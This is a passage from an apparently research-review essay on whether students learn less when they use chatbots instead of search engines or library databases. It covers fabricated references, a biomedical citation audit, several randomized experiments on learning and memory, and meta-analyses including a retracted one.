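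The researcher may not have used a chatbot, because the fabricated reference came from a website that did not disclose its use of AI. A careful student could pick up a fabricated reference in the same way. Readers have also trusted invented titles they found in a newspaper. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, the reference librarian Eddie Kristan says that requests for invented books increased after two American newspapers distributed an AI-generated summer reading list.

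The best-known figure also comes from the Library of Virginia, whose staff estimate that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions they receive by email (Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*). Only some of those questions include fabricated references, so the share that ask for non-existent works must be lower than 15%. The library serves the general public, so the figure does not describe students. The staff find unique historical documents the hardest to deal with, because there is no journal issue to look through.

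University librarians give similar accounts, but without percentages. *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, a 2023 account, quotes a library worker named Chatfield who was fooled by fabricated references "for a good 10 minutes". Marcyk says before ChatGPT she could be fairly sure a reference existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get hold of. She also finds fabricated references harder to spot than they used to be. Ojala had expected requests to fall as people learned about the problem, but they have kept coming.

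These requests waste librarians' time and show that people take chatbots' references seriously, but it's unclear what they reveal about students' habits. Someone who asks a librarian for an article wants to read it, or at least to see it. Students who copy a fabricated reference into an essay without looking for the article don't appear in these accounts. A rise in impossible requests could therefore mean that more people rely on chatbots, or that more of them follow up what chatbots tell them.

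### Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers also publish fabricated references, despite having co-authors, reviewers and editors who could catch them. In May 2026, Topaz and most of the colleagues who later tested the 26 models published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the audit found that the proportion of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

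The share of papers with fabricated references rose roughly tenfold. The twelvefold rise that some reports mention is in the number of fabricated references, which grew faster because some papers contain several. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

The true numbers are probably higher. As Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains, the audit covered only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. It therefore included a fabricated reference only if a person or program had given it the identifier of a real but unrelated article.

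The audit could not establish what caused the rise. AI writing tools are a likely cause, because the rise became steep in mid-2024 as they spread, but Topaz and his colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research papers. Even in early 2026, the audit found no fabricated references in more than 99% of papers. Most authors either do not take references from chatbots or check them first.

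The audit can't show whether students are more or less careless than published authors, but it does show that an article from a library database can contain a reference to a work that does not exist. A student who copies that reference will repeat the error without using a chatbot. Publishers have been slow to correct such papers. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), 98.4% of them had received no publisher action at the time of the audit. People who teach research skills also make these errors. Retraction Watch also reported on an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references were to non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors.

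### Real references that the student never read

A fabricated reference proves that the student did not read the work, because the work doesn't exist. Even when a reference is real, the student may have copied it from a chatbot, another article's bibliography or a friend without reading the work.

Citing unread work is much older than AI. Ojala, who once had a job checking bibliographies, says scholars do not read everything they cite. Her example is Jaroslav Hlava, who published a paper on dysentery in 1887. Someone who knew no Czech mistook its title for the author's name, and the paper was credited to "O. Uplavici" until 1938. Scholars who opened the original might well have noticed the error.

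As chatbots improve, fabricated references become a worse measure of students' engagement with sources. A lecturer who found an invented article in an essay in 2023 knew that the student had not opened it, but a student in 2026 can take ten real references from a better chatbot and open none of them without the lecturer being able to tell from the references. The fabrication rate in student essays could therefore fall to zero even if students read less than before.

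A student who leaves an irrelevant article in her bibliography has probably not read it closely. Of the chatbot references that Michigan's students confirmed as real, only 58% were relevant to the essay's topic according to the library's account, although Sevryugina gives the figure as about three-quarters in a shorter summary. A relevant article may also be unread, because a chatbot can choose it by its abstract.

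Comparing each cited source with the sentence that cites it would be more informative. Topaz and colleagues did not attempt this in their test of 26 models because it requires experts to read the articles. The comparison can expose errors that no database search would find. For example, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a quotation that an AI tool attributed to an article but that came from a referee's comment. The article exists and its reference could be flawless, but a student would not find the quotation in it.

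Researchers could do the same with a sample of student essays, then ask each student to explain, without notes, the findings of one of her sources. If she could not, she might never have opened it, or might have read it and forgotten.

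## Experiments comparing chatbots with search engines

Several experiments come close to that test by randomly assigning people to research a topic with either a chatbot or a search engine, then having them write down what they learned. Random assignment avoids a problem that affects the surveys and usage records, which is that careful students may prefer Google. These experiments provide evidence mainly about engagement and short-term learning. The longest lasted eight days, so none could detect a lasting loss of skill.

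### Twenty minutes on sunscreen

In spring 2023, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer gave 91 students at a German university a question from a fictitious friend, Paul, who wanted to know whether to use sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles (*Cognitive ease at a cost*, 2024). Paul knew of some advantages, such as strong protection without chemical filters that can cause allergies, but worried that the particles might harm his health. The researchers excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, who might already have known the answer.

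The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to ChatGPT and 47 to Google, and gave everyone exactly 20 minutes. The students then rated how demanding the search had been. Finally, they wrote Paul a recommendation with reasons, without looking back at their web pages or chats.

Two raters counted how many of seven relevant points each student made. One point was that sprays are risky because people can inhale the particles, and another was that a coating can make the particles safer. No student made more than four points. Google users averaged 1.87 points and ChatGPT users 1.20.

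We can compare this gap with those in other experiments by dividing it by the typical spread of the scores. The standard deviations were 1.10 for Google users and 0.77 for ChatGPT users, or about 0.95 when pooled, so the gap of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment on learning. The average Google user scored higher than roughly three-quarters of the ChatGPT users. In absolute terms, though, the difference was two-thirds of one argument.

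Stadler and colleagues call this score the quality of the students' justifications and conclude that ChatGPT users reasoned less well. But the raters counted the points each student made without grading how well the student argued for them. A student who defended one point carefully would score lower than one who listed three without explanation. The score is better evidence of how much relevant material students took in and used than of how well they reasoned.

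The students also rated three types of cognitive load on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Type of load | What an example statement was about | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The task being very complex | 4.43 | 3.16 |
| Extraneous | Difficulty recognising the most important information | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| Germane | Difficulty connecting the main content | 4.79 | 3.14 |

ChatGPT users reported less of all three types of cognitive load, and the gap was widest for germane load, which is supposed to be the useful kind. This is probably not direct evidence that ChatGPT removed useful work, because the example item is about how difficult it was to connect the content, not how much effort the student put into connecting it. A student who strongly agreed that it was difficult may have worked hard at it, or may have got confused and given up. The three ratings were also moderately correlated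 (0.43 to 0.56), so students may partly have been reporting a general sense of how hard the search was.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers concluded that the difference in germane load fully accounted for the difference in scores. The estimated effect through germane load was 0.15 and statistically significant. The remaining effect was larger, at 0.19, but its estimate was too imprecise to reach significance. Germane load may therefore explain part of the gap, but this experiment cannot show that it explains all of it.

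Stadler and colleagues also expected ChatGPT users to give more uniform advice, because most chatbots are designed to give a definitive answer while a search engine returns a range of results. The data did not support this. Of the ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen, nine advised against it and seven were neutral, compared with 24, 15 and eight of the Google users. These differences could easily arise by chance. However, sorting the answers into three categories is a crude test, because it does not show whether students who made the same recommendation gave similar reasons or used similar wording.

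This early result comes from a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. The researchers could not assume that students knew how to use ChatGPT, so they had it introduce itself before the task began. Google users could read current websites, while ChatGPT users relied on what the model had learned in training. If its answers left out some of the seven points, its users had less chance to learn them. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT users may also have finished early and had to wait out the rest of their 20 minutes.

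### The same facts as a summary or as links

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). They designed one of the experiments to rule out missing facts as the cause of the gap. If missing facts were the cause, better chatbots would close it.

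Hedrih (2026) describes the main experiments in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to know how to plant a vegetable garden. One group learned about it through Google and the other through ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote advice for the friend.

The second experiment, with 1,979 people, used the same task but allowed only one query. The researchers gave every participant the same information, regardless of what they typed. One group received it as a series of linked websites and the other as a ChatGPT-style summary.

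The third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, this time for advice on leading a healthier life. Using Google for both ruled out different reactions to the Google and ChatGPT brands as an explanation. The experiment also resembles the experience of a student who never opens a chatbot but reads the AI answer at the top of her search results.

The pattern was the same throughout. People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter, more similar to one another and less original. The last two results differ from those of the sunscreen study, where uniformity did not increase. This is probably because Melumad and Yun compared the whole text rather than only the final recommendation.

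Yun's explanation, in an announcement by his university, NMSU, is that a search engine makes people write queries, compare sources and combine what they find, while an AI summary does all of this for them. The second experiment supports this explanation because both groups had the same facts to work with. But a summary is also quicker to read than a set of web pages, and people who spend longer on a topic tend to have more to write about it.

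Many of these measures concern what people think they learned or how much they chose to write. A participant who knew a lot about vegetables could still write only two lines of advice. The readers' ratings are useful because they don't depend on the writers' opinions of themselves. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing which tool the writer had used. They found the advice written from AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. However, they were rating the text, and a test of the writers' knowledge might have produced a smaller or larger gap.

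Hedrih reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and samples this big can detect even small differences. An experiment with 1,104 people will usually detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations, a quarter of the gap in the sunscreen study. A lecturer would hardly notice a difference that small between two groups of essays. Melumad and Yun have therefore made a good case that the effect is real, but these results alone do not show that it is big enough to worry about.

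One of the seven experiments is especially relevant to library resources. About 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and the results were the same as before. Only about one in four clicked any links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Most read only the summary, an example of zero-click use.

Students might behave better than these participants did. Hedrih points out that the participants were paid the same however good their advice was, whereas a student who ignores the sources may lose marks. Later experiments in the series found the same pattern with topics that mattered personally to participants, though personal interest is a somewhat different incentive from having a lecturer check one's bibliography.

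Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News Explores that people who follow a chatbot's links or check its facts would get some of the benefits of searching. He does not think people need to give up chatbots. He thinks the experiments show that people left to themselves don't use chatbots as well as they could.

### When people could check the chatbot's answers

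In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026) recruited 60 adults, mostly in their twenties and thirties, through emails and posters at Université Laval in Quebec. Half used Google with its AI features switched off. The other half used Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and could check its answers on the web whenever they liked.

All participants answered 12 questions, such as what environmental challenges sea turtles face, in 75 to 100 words each. About half an hour after the last question, they took an unannounced memory test with one short question on each topic. Marois and colleagues expected the chatbot group to find the work easier and to remember less.

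Chatbot users found the work easier than Google users did. They rated their effort at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8, and the mental demand at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 5.7. They also opened fewer websites, averaging 0.6 per question compared with 1.5. Yet their written answers were just as accurate, at 54% compared with 53%.

On the memory test, chatbot users scored 43.3% and Google users 50.6%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Marois and colleagues report that memory performance "remained similar". This result does not show that chatbots are harmless to memory.

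After exclusions, 27 chatbot users and 29 Google users remained from a sample of 60. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.75 standard deviations, or around 15 percentage points here. The observed gap was seven points, roughly 0.36 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, about three in four experiments of this size would fail to detect it, and a reliable test would need about 240 people. The researchers' Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for a difference against the evidence for none, found only what they call "anecdotal" support for the tool making no difference to memory.

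In the chatbot group, the 17 people who checked at least one answer on the web scored 51.2% on the memory test, about the same as the Google users. The 10 who never checked scored 29.8%.

People chose whether to check the chatbot's answers, so this result doesn't show that checking protects memory. Those who checked may have been more curious or more conscientious, in which case they would have remembered more anyway. Marois and colleagues suggest a better experiment, in which some chatbot users must check every answer and others cannot check at all.

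Google users also pasted in many of their answers without changing a word (49%, compared with 58% for chatbot users). In both groups, people who pasted more remembered less, and people who opened more websites remembered more. The link between opening websites and remembering was stronger among Google users (a correlation of 0.68) than among chatbot users (0.45). The researchers ran many exploratory analyses on small groups, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

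Google users who wrote more accurate answers also tended to remember more half an hour later (a correlation of 0.55), but among chatbot users there was almost no relationship (0.07). If that difference holds up in larger samples, lecturers can use the quality of a student's answer to judge, to some extent, how much she learned if she searched the web, but hardly at all if she used a chatbot.

### Newer models and longer use

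Phi-3 was far weaker than the chatbots students now use. *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) tested a more capable model, GPT-5 mini, and found no disadvantage for the people who used it.

Researchers gave each of 194 participants one of four debated statements, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first listed the arguments they knew on both sides. They then researched the topic for as long as they liked, using either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or an ordinary search engine, listed arguments again, and explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored each explanation from 0 to 4 for its coherence and the perspectives it mentioned. Before collecting the data, they had published a plan predicting that chatbot users would do worse on both measures.

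Chatbot users averaged 2.77 new arguments and search engine users 2.58. Their average reasoning scores were 2.82 and 2.85. Both differences could easily be due to chance. This result is more informative than the memory test at Laval because the sample was more than three times as big. Based on the standard errors Yu and Karatoprak Ersen report, chatbot users are unlikely to have a disadvantage of more than about a third of a standard deviation on either measure, so these results conflict with a gap of 0.7 standard deviations.

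The topics may have made the two tools look more alike than they are. Most adults have heard the main arguments about school uniforms and social media, so they had less to learn from either tool. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen raise this point and suggest testing newer, more complex debates. About two-thirds of the participants lived in South Africa, and fewer than a third were aged 25 or under, so the group was not typical of undergraduates.

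The scoring also had some oddities. The researchers had planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before from the number they listed after, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so they counted new ones instead. This was sensible, but it means they chose one of their two main measures after seeing the data. They also used GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, for most of the scoring. A researcher rescored 20 answers for each measure and agreed almost completely with the model's scores.

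In *Search or Chat?*, people took about eight minutes with the chatbot and five and a half with the search engine. *Learning by Chatting?* followed people who used ChatGPT or Google for eight days to learn about nutrition and meal planning. They spent at least ten minutes a day on a set topic, kept a diary of how they had looked for information, and took a test at the end. The Google group added a code to each search to remove the AI Overview.

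The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of 17 on the final test, and the Google group averaged 12.86. The researchers describe this as a trend and report a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the tools made no difference) of 0.069. This appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in Google's favour. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference between the tools.

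Dropouts are a bigger problem, because only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable after more than half of the participants have left.

The diaries are more informative than the scores. The researchers coded 98 entries from the ChatGPT group and 140 from the Google group by what participants said they had done.

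| What people described | ChatGPT entries | Google entries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a broad question | 67% | 96% |
| Browsing without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking a claim against another source | 3% | 19% |

These percentages reflect what people thought worth writing down, and the researchers warn against treating them as measurements. Even so, none of the ChatGPT group's 98 entries mentioned choosing information by its credibility. Part of the reason must be that ChatGPT gives its users little to choose between. The Google group described both judging and comparing sources.

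The diaries also suggest why ChatGPT users did worse on two of the nine multiple-choice questions. After the eight days, 95% of the Google group could interpret a nutrition label correctly, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group, although the groups had done about equally well at the start. Several ChatGPT users had complained that they never saw a real label. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, the Google group scored 57% and the ChatGPT group 21%, and one participant noted that ChatGPT had answered as if everyone eats meat. On these questions, the content of ChatGPT's answers seems to have been a problem, in addition to the effort it saved people. The groups were small, though, so either difference could be partly due to chance.

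*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) compared how each of 20 university students did with ChatGPT and with Google. The students used one tool to research how the internet works and the other to research how the power grid works, in varying order. Using ChatGPT seemed to lead to richer interactions, but not to broadly better learning. This is a reason for caution about expecting students to learn more from conversation with a chatbot than from a list of links, though a study of 20 students could have missed a modest benefit.

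### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People analysed | AI tool | Main test | Result for people who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | 91 | GPT-3.5 | Relevant points about an unfamiliar topic | Clearly worse |
| Melumad and Yun, as Hedrih reports | 10,462 in seven experiments | ChatGPT, AI Overviews and prepared summaries | Advice for a friend | Worse |
| Marois and colleagues | 56 | Phi-3, with checking allowed | Unexpected memory test | Lower, but inconclusive |
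| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 194 | GPT-5 mini | New arguments and reasoning on a familiar topic | No difference |
| *Learning by Chatting?* | 35 | ChatGPT | Knowledge test after eight days | Lower, but inconclusive |

A better model probably helps, because its answers are more complete, but this may not fully explain why the table shows harm to learning from GPT-3.5 and not from GPT-5 mini. Melumad and Yun's second experiment gave both groups the same facts, and the people who read a summary still wrote thinner advice. More complete answers would not remove a disadvantage that comes from reading a summary instead of making one.

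The choice of task probably explains more. Few students know anything about nanoparticles, so almost everything they wrote to Paul had to come from their 20 minutes of research, whereas someone writing about school uniforms can draw on opinions formed over years. University essays are usually closer to the sunscreen task because lecturers set topics that students don't yet know, so the null result on familiar debates gives only limited reassurance about them.

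The experiments also differ in how long chatbot users spent on the task. Melumad and Yun's AI users spent less time learning than the other participants and produced worse advice. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent almost 50% longer than the search engine users and did equally well. This fits the idea that chatbots do harm mainly by letting people stop early. Stadler and colleagues' experiment fits less well, because both groups had the same 20 minutes, unless the ChatGPT users spent some of that time doing nothing. None of the experiments tested the idea directly by varying how long people had to keep working.

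Results also depend on what researchers measure. Chatbots tend to look good, or at least harmless, when people are scored while still using them, as with the written answers at Laval. *The Answer Machine*, a review of a 2026 paper by Li, Liu and Ye, reports that students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher during practice than students who had only a search engine. Like a mark for an AI-assisted essay, that score includes the chatbot's contribution. Satisfaction ratings are no better a guide to learning. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people finished faster with ChatGPT than with Google and thought its information was better, even though ChatGPT struggled with fact-checking tasks.

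Marois and colleagues think the freedom to verify answers may explain why their chatbot group did not clearly do worse, unlike chatbot users in some other experiments, including Kosmyna's brain-recording study. This is the most hopeful explanation, because a teacher or a software company could act on it, but freedom alone does not seem to be enough. At Laval, 17 of the 27 chatbot users checked at least one answer, whereas only about a quarter of the people in Melumad and Yun's experiment clicked a link. The Laval participants may have checked more because they had 12 questions to answer instead of one task, or because they had more reason to doubt a small model's answers.

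If the second reason is right, people could check answers less often as chatbots improve. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) add that AI-based search makes checking harder because it offers fewer reliable cues for judging accuracy than a traditional search engine and displays its links less prominently. Search engine users have to choose a result before they can read anything, while chatbot users get a finished answer and have to decide whether to do the extra work of opening the small links beneath it.

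The most common finding is that people put less effort into searching with AI. Participants in Germany and Quebec reported less mental work, and those at Laval opened fewer websites. *Search or Chat?* is a partial exception because its chatbot users spent longer on the task, though it is not known whether they were more absorbed or just had more text to read. It is less certain that reduced effort leads to less learning. The case for this is strongest when the topic is unfamiliar, and when people accept the first answer and stop searching.

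### From Google to library databases

These experiments nearly always compared a chatbot with Google or another general search engine, and none used a library database, a discovery service or Google Scholar. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024) adds books to the comparison, but reading a book differs from finding and choosing articles in a database. The claim that students think less with chatbots than with library resources is therefore an inference from comparisons with general search engines.

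The gap would plausibly be wider with a library database. A student who searches one has to put her question into the field's own terms and then work out why research articles disagree, which takes more thought than comparing two gardening websites. If people learn by doing this work, a student who uses a chatbot instead of a database misses more learning than someone who uses it instead of Google.

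The gap could also be narrower. A database shows an abstract for most articles, and an abstract is already a summary. Students who read only abstracts miss much of the work that Melumad and Yun consider valuable, although they still have to compare one abstract with another. Databases also contain mostly scholarly material, so students have less need to ask whether a source is credible, as the Google users in *Learning by Chatting?* did in almost a third of their diary entries. Some students will find a database so frustrating that they give up after one search, and they might learn more from a chatbot.

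The version of Google used in these experiments is no longer the one most students use. The Laval researchers switched off its AI Overviews, and *Learning by Chatting?* had participants remove them from every search, because otherwise both groups would have been reading AI summaries. A library database without an AI search assistant is one of the few places where a student's search still returns only a list of sources. That makes it a better comparison than Google for future experiments, and it is also the comparison librarians need.

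Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign students to a discovery service, a chatbot with web search, or both, give them an unfamiliar essay question, and record which articles they opened. A week later, the students would explain without notes why two of the studies they had used disagree. To detect a difference as small as the memory difference found at Laval, each group would need about 120 students, fewer than many first-year psychology courses enrol.

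## Experiments on studying and writing with AI

After finding sources, a student still has to learn from them and write the essay. She can ask a chatbot to explain a hard passage, which may help her understand it. She can also ask it to write a paragraph for her, and then she may never need to understand the passage. Experiments on studying and writing with AI test what people know afterwards, sometimes weeks later.

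### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute talk for a small group of classmates. He randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT. The other half could use course notes, textbooks, ordinary search engines and library databases such as Scopus, but no AI. This trial comes closer than the search experiments to the comparison librarians care about, although Barcaui did not record how much the students used the databases.

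About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students to a session without telling them its purpose and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 ChatGPT users who came averaged 57.5%, and the 42 other students averaged 68.5%. The gap is 11 percentage points, though Barcaui sometimes calls it 11%. In relative terms, the ChatGPT users scored 16% lower. The difference is 0.68 standard deviations, about the same as in Stadler and colleagues' sunscreen experiment.

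ChatGPT users also reported studying for 45% less time, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Their scores were 16% lower on average, but a student with another deadline might accept that to save time.

ChatGPT users' shorter study time could explain the whole gap. Barcaui argues that it does not, because a difference of 0.65 points out of 10 remained after he adjusted for study time. But the two groups' study times hardly overlapped. If the times followed a bell curve, only about one in seven of the comparison group studied for less than the overall average of 4.5 hours, and only about one in ten ChatGPT users studied for more. The adjustment therefore depends heavily on the few students whose study times were unusual for their group. The paper's statistics for study time are also inconsistent, because the averages and spreads imply a t-value (a measure of how clearly two groups differ)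 of about 11, but the paper reports 4.92.

Barcaui also concludes that ChatGPT users forgot faster, but the trial cannot show this. His forgetting curves assume, without measurement, that both groups started at 100% on the first day. The ChatGPT users may instead have learned less to begin with.

Another weakness is that the test covered every topic in the set, although each student had researched only one. Much of the score must therefore reflect classmates' talks, earlier knowledge or guesswork. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI, and if some of them used it, the true gap may be larger.

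### When everyone has the same time

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) kept study time equal and got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. Staff watched the room to make sure the others did not.

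Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. The students who had been given access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations), and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations) on another test. These differences are modest, since 7.2 points is about a third of a question on the first test. But graders also preferred the essays that these students wrote a week later without any help, by 0.24 standard deviations.

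On average, both groups spent the same amount of time learning, but students with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching, a shift of about five percentage points. This matches the prediction by defenders of AI that students will put the effort they save into the sources.

Contractor and Reyes also read the ChatGPT logs to see how students used it. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The students who had AI do the work handed in better essays on the day, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than the comparison group's. This fits the common advice to use AI as a tutor rather than a ghostwriter. However, the 9% were only about seven students, and they chose to use AI that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from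 the start.

The Brazilian and American results are compatible if ChatGPT does harm mainly by letting students stop early, although the sunscreen experiment suggests that time is not the whole explanation. The trials also differ in other ways, including the delay, which was one week in one trial and more than six in the other. Contractor and Reyes have the better evidence on how much students learn per minute. But most coursework resembles the Brazilian trial, since students don't have to spend the time they save on more reading.

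### Quoting from an essay just written

The best-known writing experiment is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 54 people, most of them students, from five universities around Boston and randomly assigned 18 to each of three groups. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use any website but no AI, and the third could use no tools. In each of three sessions, participants wrote for 20 minutes on a question from the SAT, an American university entrance test. The questions asked for opinions, such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support, so nobody needed sources to answer them.

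After each session, an interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from their essay without looking. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users struggled to quote anything, compared with two people in each of the other groups, and no ChatGPT user quoted a sentence correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT users who gave no correct quotation | Search engine users | People with no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
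| First | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Second | 4 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Third | 6 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

The gap shrank once people knew the question was coming. By the third session it was six people against two, and chance alone would produce a difference that big about one time in five in groups of this size. ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to. The first session is still informative because students do not usually expect to have to quote their own essays. It suggests that many ChatGPT users paid little attention to the words they handed in.

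Remembering a sentence is a narrow test of learning. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that understanding is more relevant. The study's interviewers asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the critics point out that the study's paper gives no results for that question.

Participants also said how much they felt the essay was their own. After the first session, 16 of the 18 people who wrote without tools claimed full ownership, compared with nine ChatGPT users and six search engine users. Three ChatGPT users said the essay was not theirs at all, but nobody in the other groups said this.

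### Measuring engagement while people write

Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They used these signals to estimate "connectivity", roughly how well activity at one electrode predicts activity at another a moment later. Stronger connectivity suggests that parts of the brain are coordinating more. Connectivity was 34% to 48% lower in search engine users, and up to 55% lower in ChatGPT users, than in people who wrote without tools.

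These recordings can show that the groups' brain activity differed, but not that anyone learned less or lost a skill. A difference is unsurprising, since the ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting by the third session. Stanković and colleagues note that lower connectivity may reflect a change of strategy, a shift in attention or weaker motivation. It can also be a sign of efficiency, which is how Kosmyna and colleagues themselves explain a fall in the ChatGPT group's connectivity in the third session. EEG is also poor at locating activity deep in the brain, including in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories.

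The search engine users also had much lower connectivity than people with no tools, but they could quote from their essays about as well. Lower connectivity therefore does not by itself predict worse memory.

Stanković and colleagues also object to the study's statistics. They estimate that it needed about 159 participants, roughly three times as many as it had. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses on the EEG data, and the critics could not tell how strictly they had corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. In the beta band, one of the EEG frequency ranges, a count of significant connections even favoured the ChatGPT group over the group with no tools.

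Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumber" or cause "harm" or "brain damage". They add that peer review had only just begun. The FAQ came out before the critique, and the researchers do not appear to have published a reply since. Their request for restraint is fair, but the paper's own abstract is less restrained and warns of "a likely decrease in learning skills".

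Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, asked 40 people how engaged they had been during a writing task. Those who had used ChatGPT 3.5 reported less cognitive engagement than those who had not. The participants in this online experiment were current or former linguistics students, all native Greek speakers aged 25 to 47.

The study measured only participants' ratings of their own engagement, a limitation that Georgiou acknowledges. The ratings may well be accurate, because someone who lets a chatbot write a text has less to think about. But they describe one task, so they do not show that ChatGPT makes people lazy thinkers, as the title implies, or that the participants would have thought less the next day when working without it.

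### When the writers swapped tools

Only the fourth and last session of Kosmyna and colleagues' study tested what people could do after losing access to AI. Eighteen of the 54 participants came back for it. Nine who had used ChatGPT wrote with no tools, and nine who had written with no tools used ChatGPT. Nobody from the search engine group took part. This small session is the main basis for the study's idea of "cognitive debt", in which people who rely on AI save effort now but think less well later.

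Seven of the nine people in one group could not quote from their new essays, compared with one of nine in the other, but the paper contradicts itself about which group did worse. Its results section says it was the people using ChatGPT that day, which would only repeat the first session's finding. Its discussion says it was the former ChatGPT users, who were now writing on their own, which would suggest that the effect had lasted. Stanković and colleagues noticed the contradiction. Until someone resolves it, the result cannot count as evidence of lasting harm.

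The brain recordings from this session are also less worrying than the paper makes them sound. The former ChatGPT users were writing without tools for the first time in the study, and their connectivity was stronger than the no-tools group's had been in its first session. Kosmyna and colleagues emphasise that it was weaker than the no-tools group's had been in its second and third sessions. The stronger connectivity does not show that ChatGPT had helped, because the former ChatGPT users had the advantage of having already written about the topic, but it does not look like a debt either.

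In the same session, the researchers offered each person the three topics they had chosen in earlier sessions. All nine people who had written without tools recognised all three topics, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. A difference this big is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that the ChatGPT users' essays had made less of an impression on them, but it doesn't show that they had lost the ability to write an essay.

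### Why meta-analyses find gains

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are much more positive. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT's impact on student learning outcomes*, pooled 35 experiments with 4,193 participants and found an average gain of 0.67 standard deviations. Two papers at an April 2026 conference in Los Angeles also reported gains. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* found an average gain of 0.69 standard deviations across 56 studies, with large gains in critical thinking. *Generative AI in Education* found an average gain of 1.19 across 53 studies, enough to lift an average student above about 88% of the comparison group.

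The journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted one of the most widely read of these papers on 22 April 2026 (*Retraction Note*, Wang and Fan, 2026). Wang and Fan had combined 51 studies and reported a gain of 0.87 in learning performance and a moderate gain in higher-order thinking, which covers skills such as analysis and evaluation and overlaps with critical thinking. In a preprint, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, other researchers had challenged the quality of the analysis. According to GovTech, the publisher cited discrepancies that "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis". TechSpot reports that Wang and Fan had not responded to the journal about the retraction.

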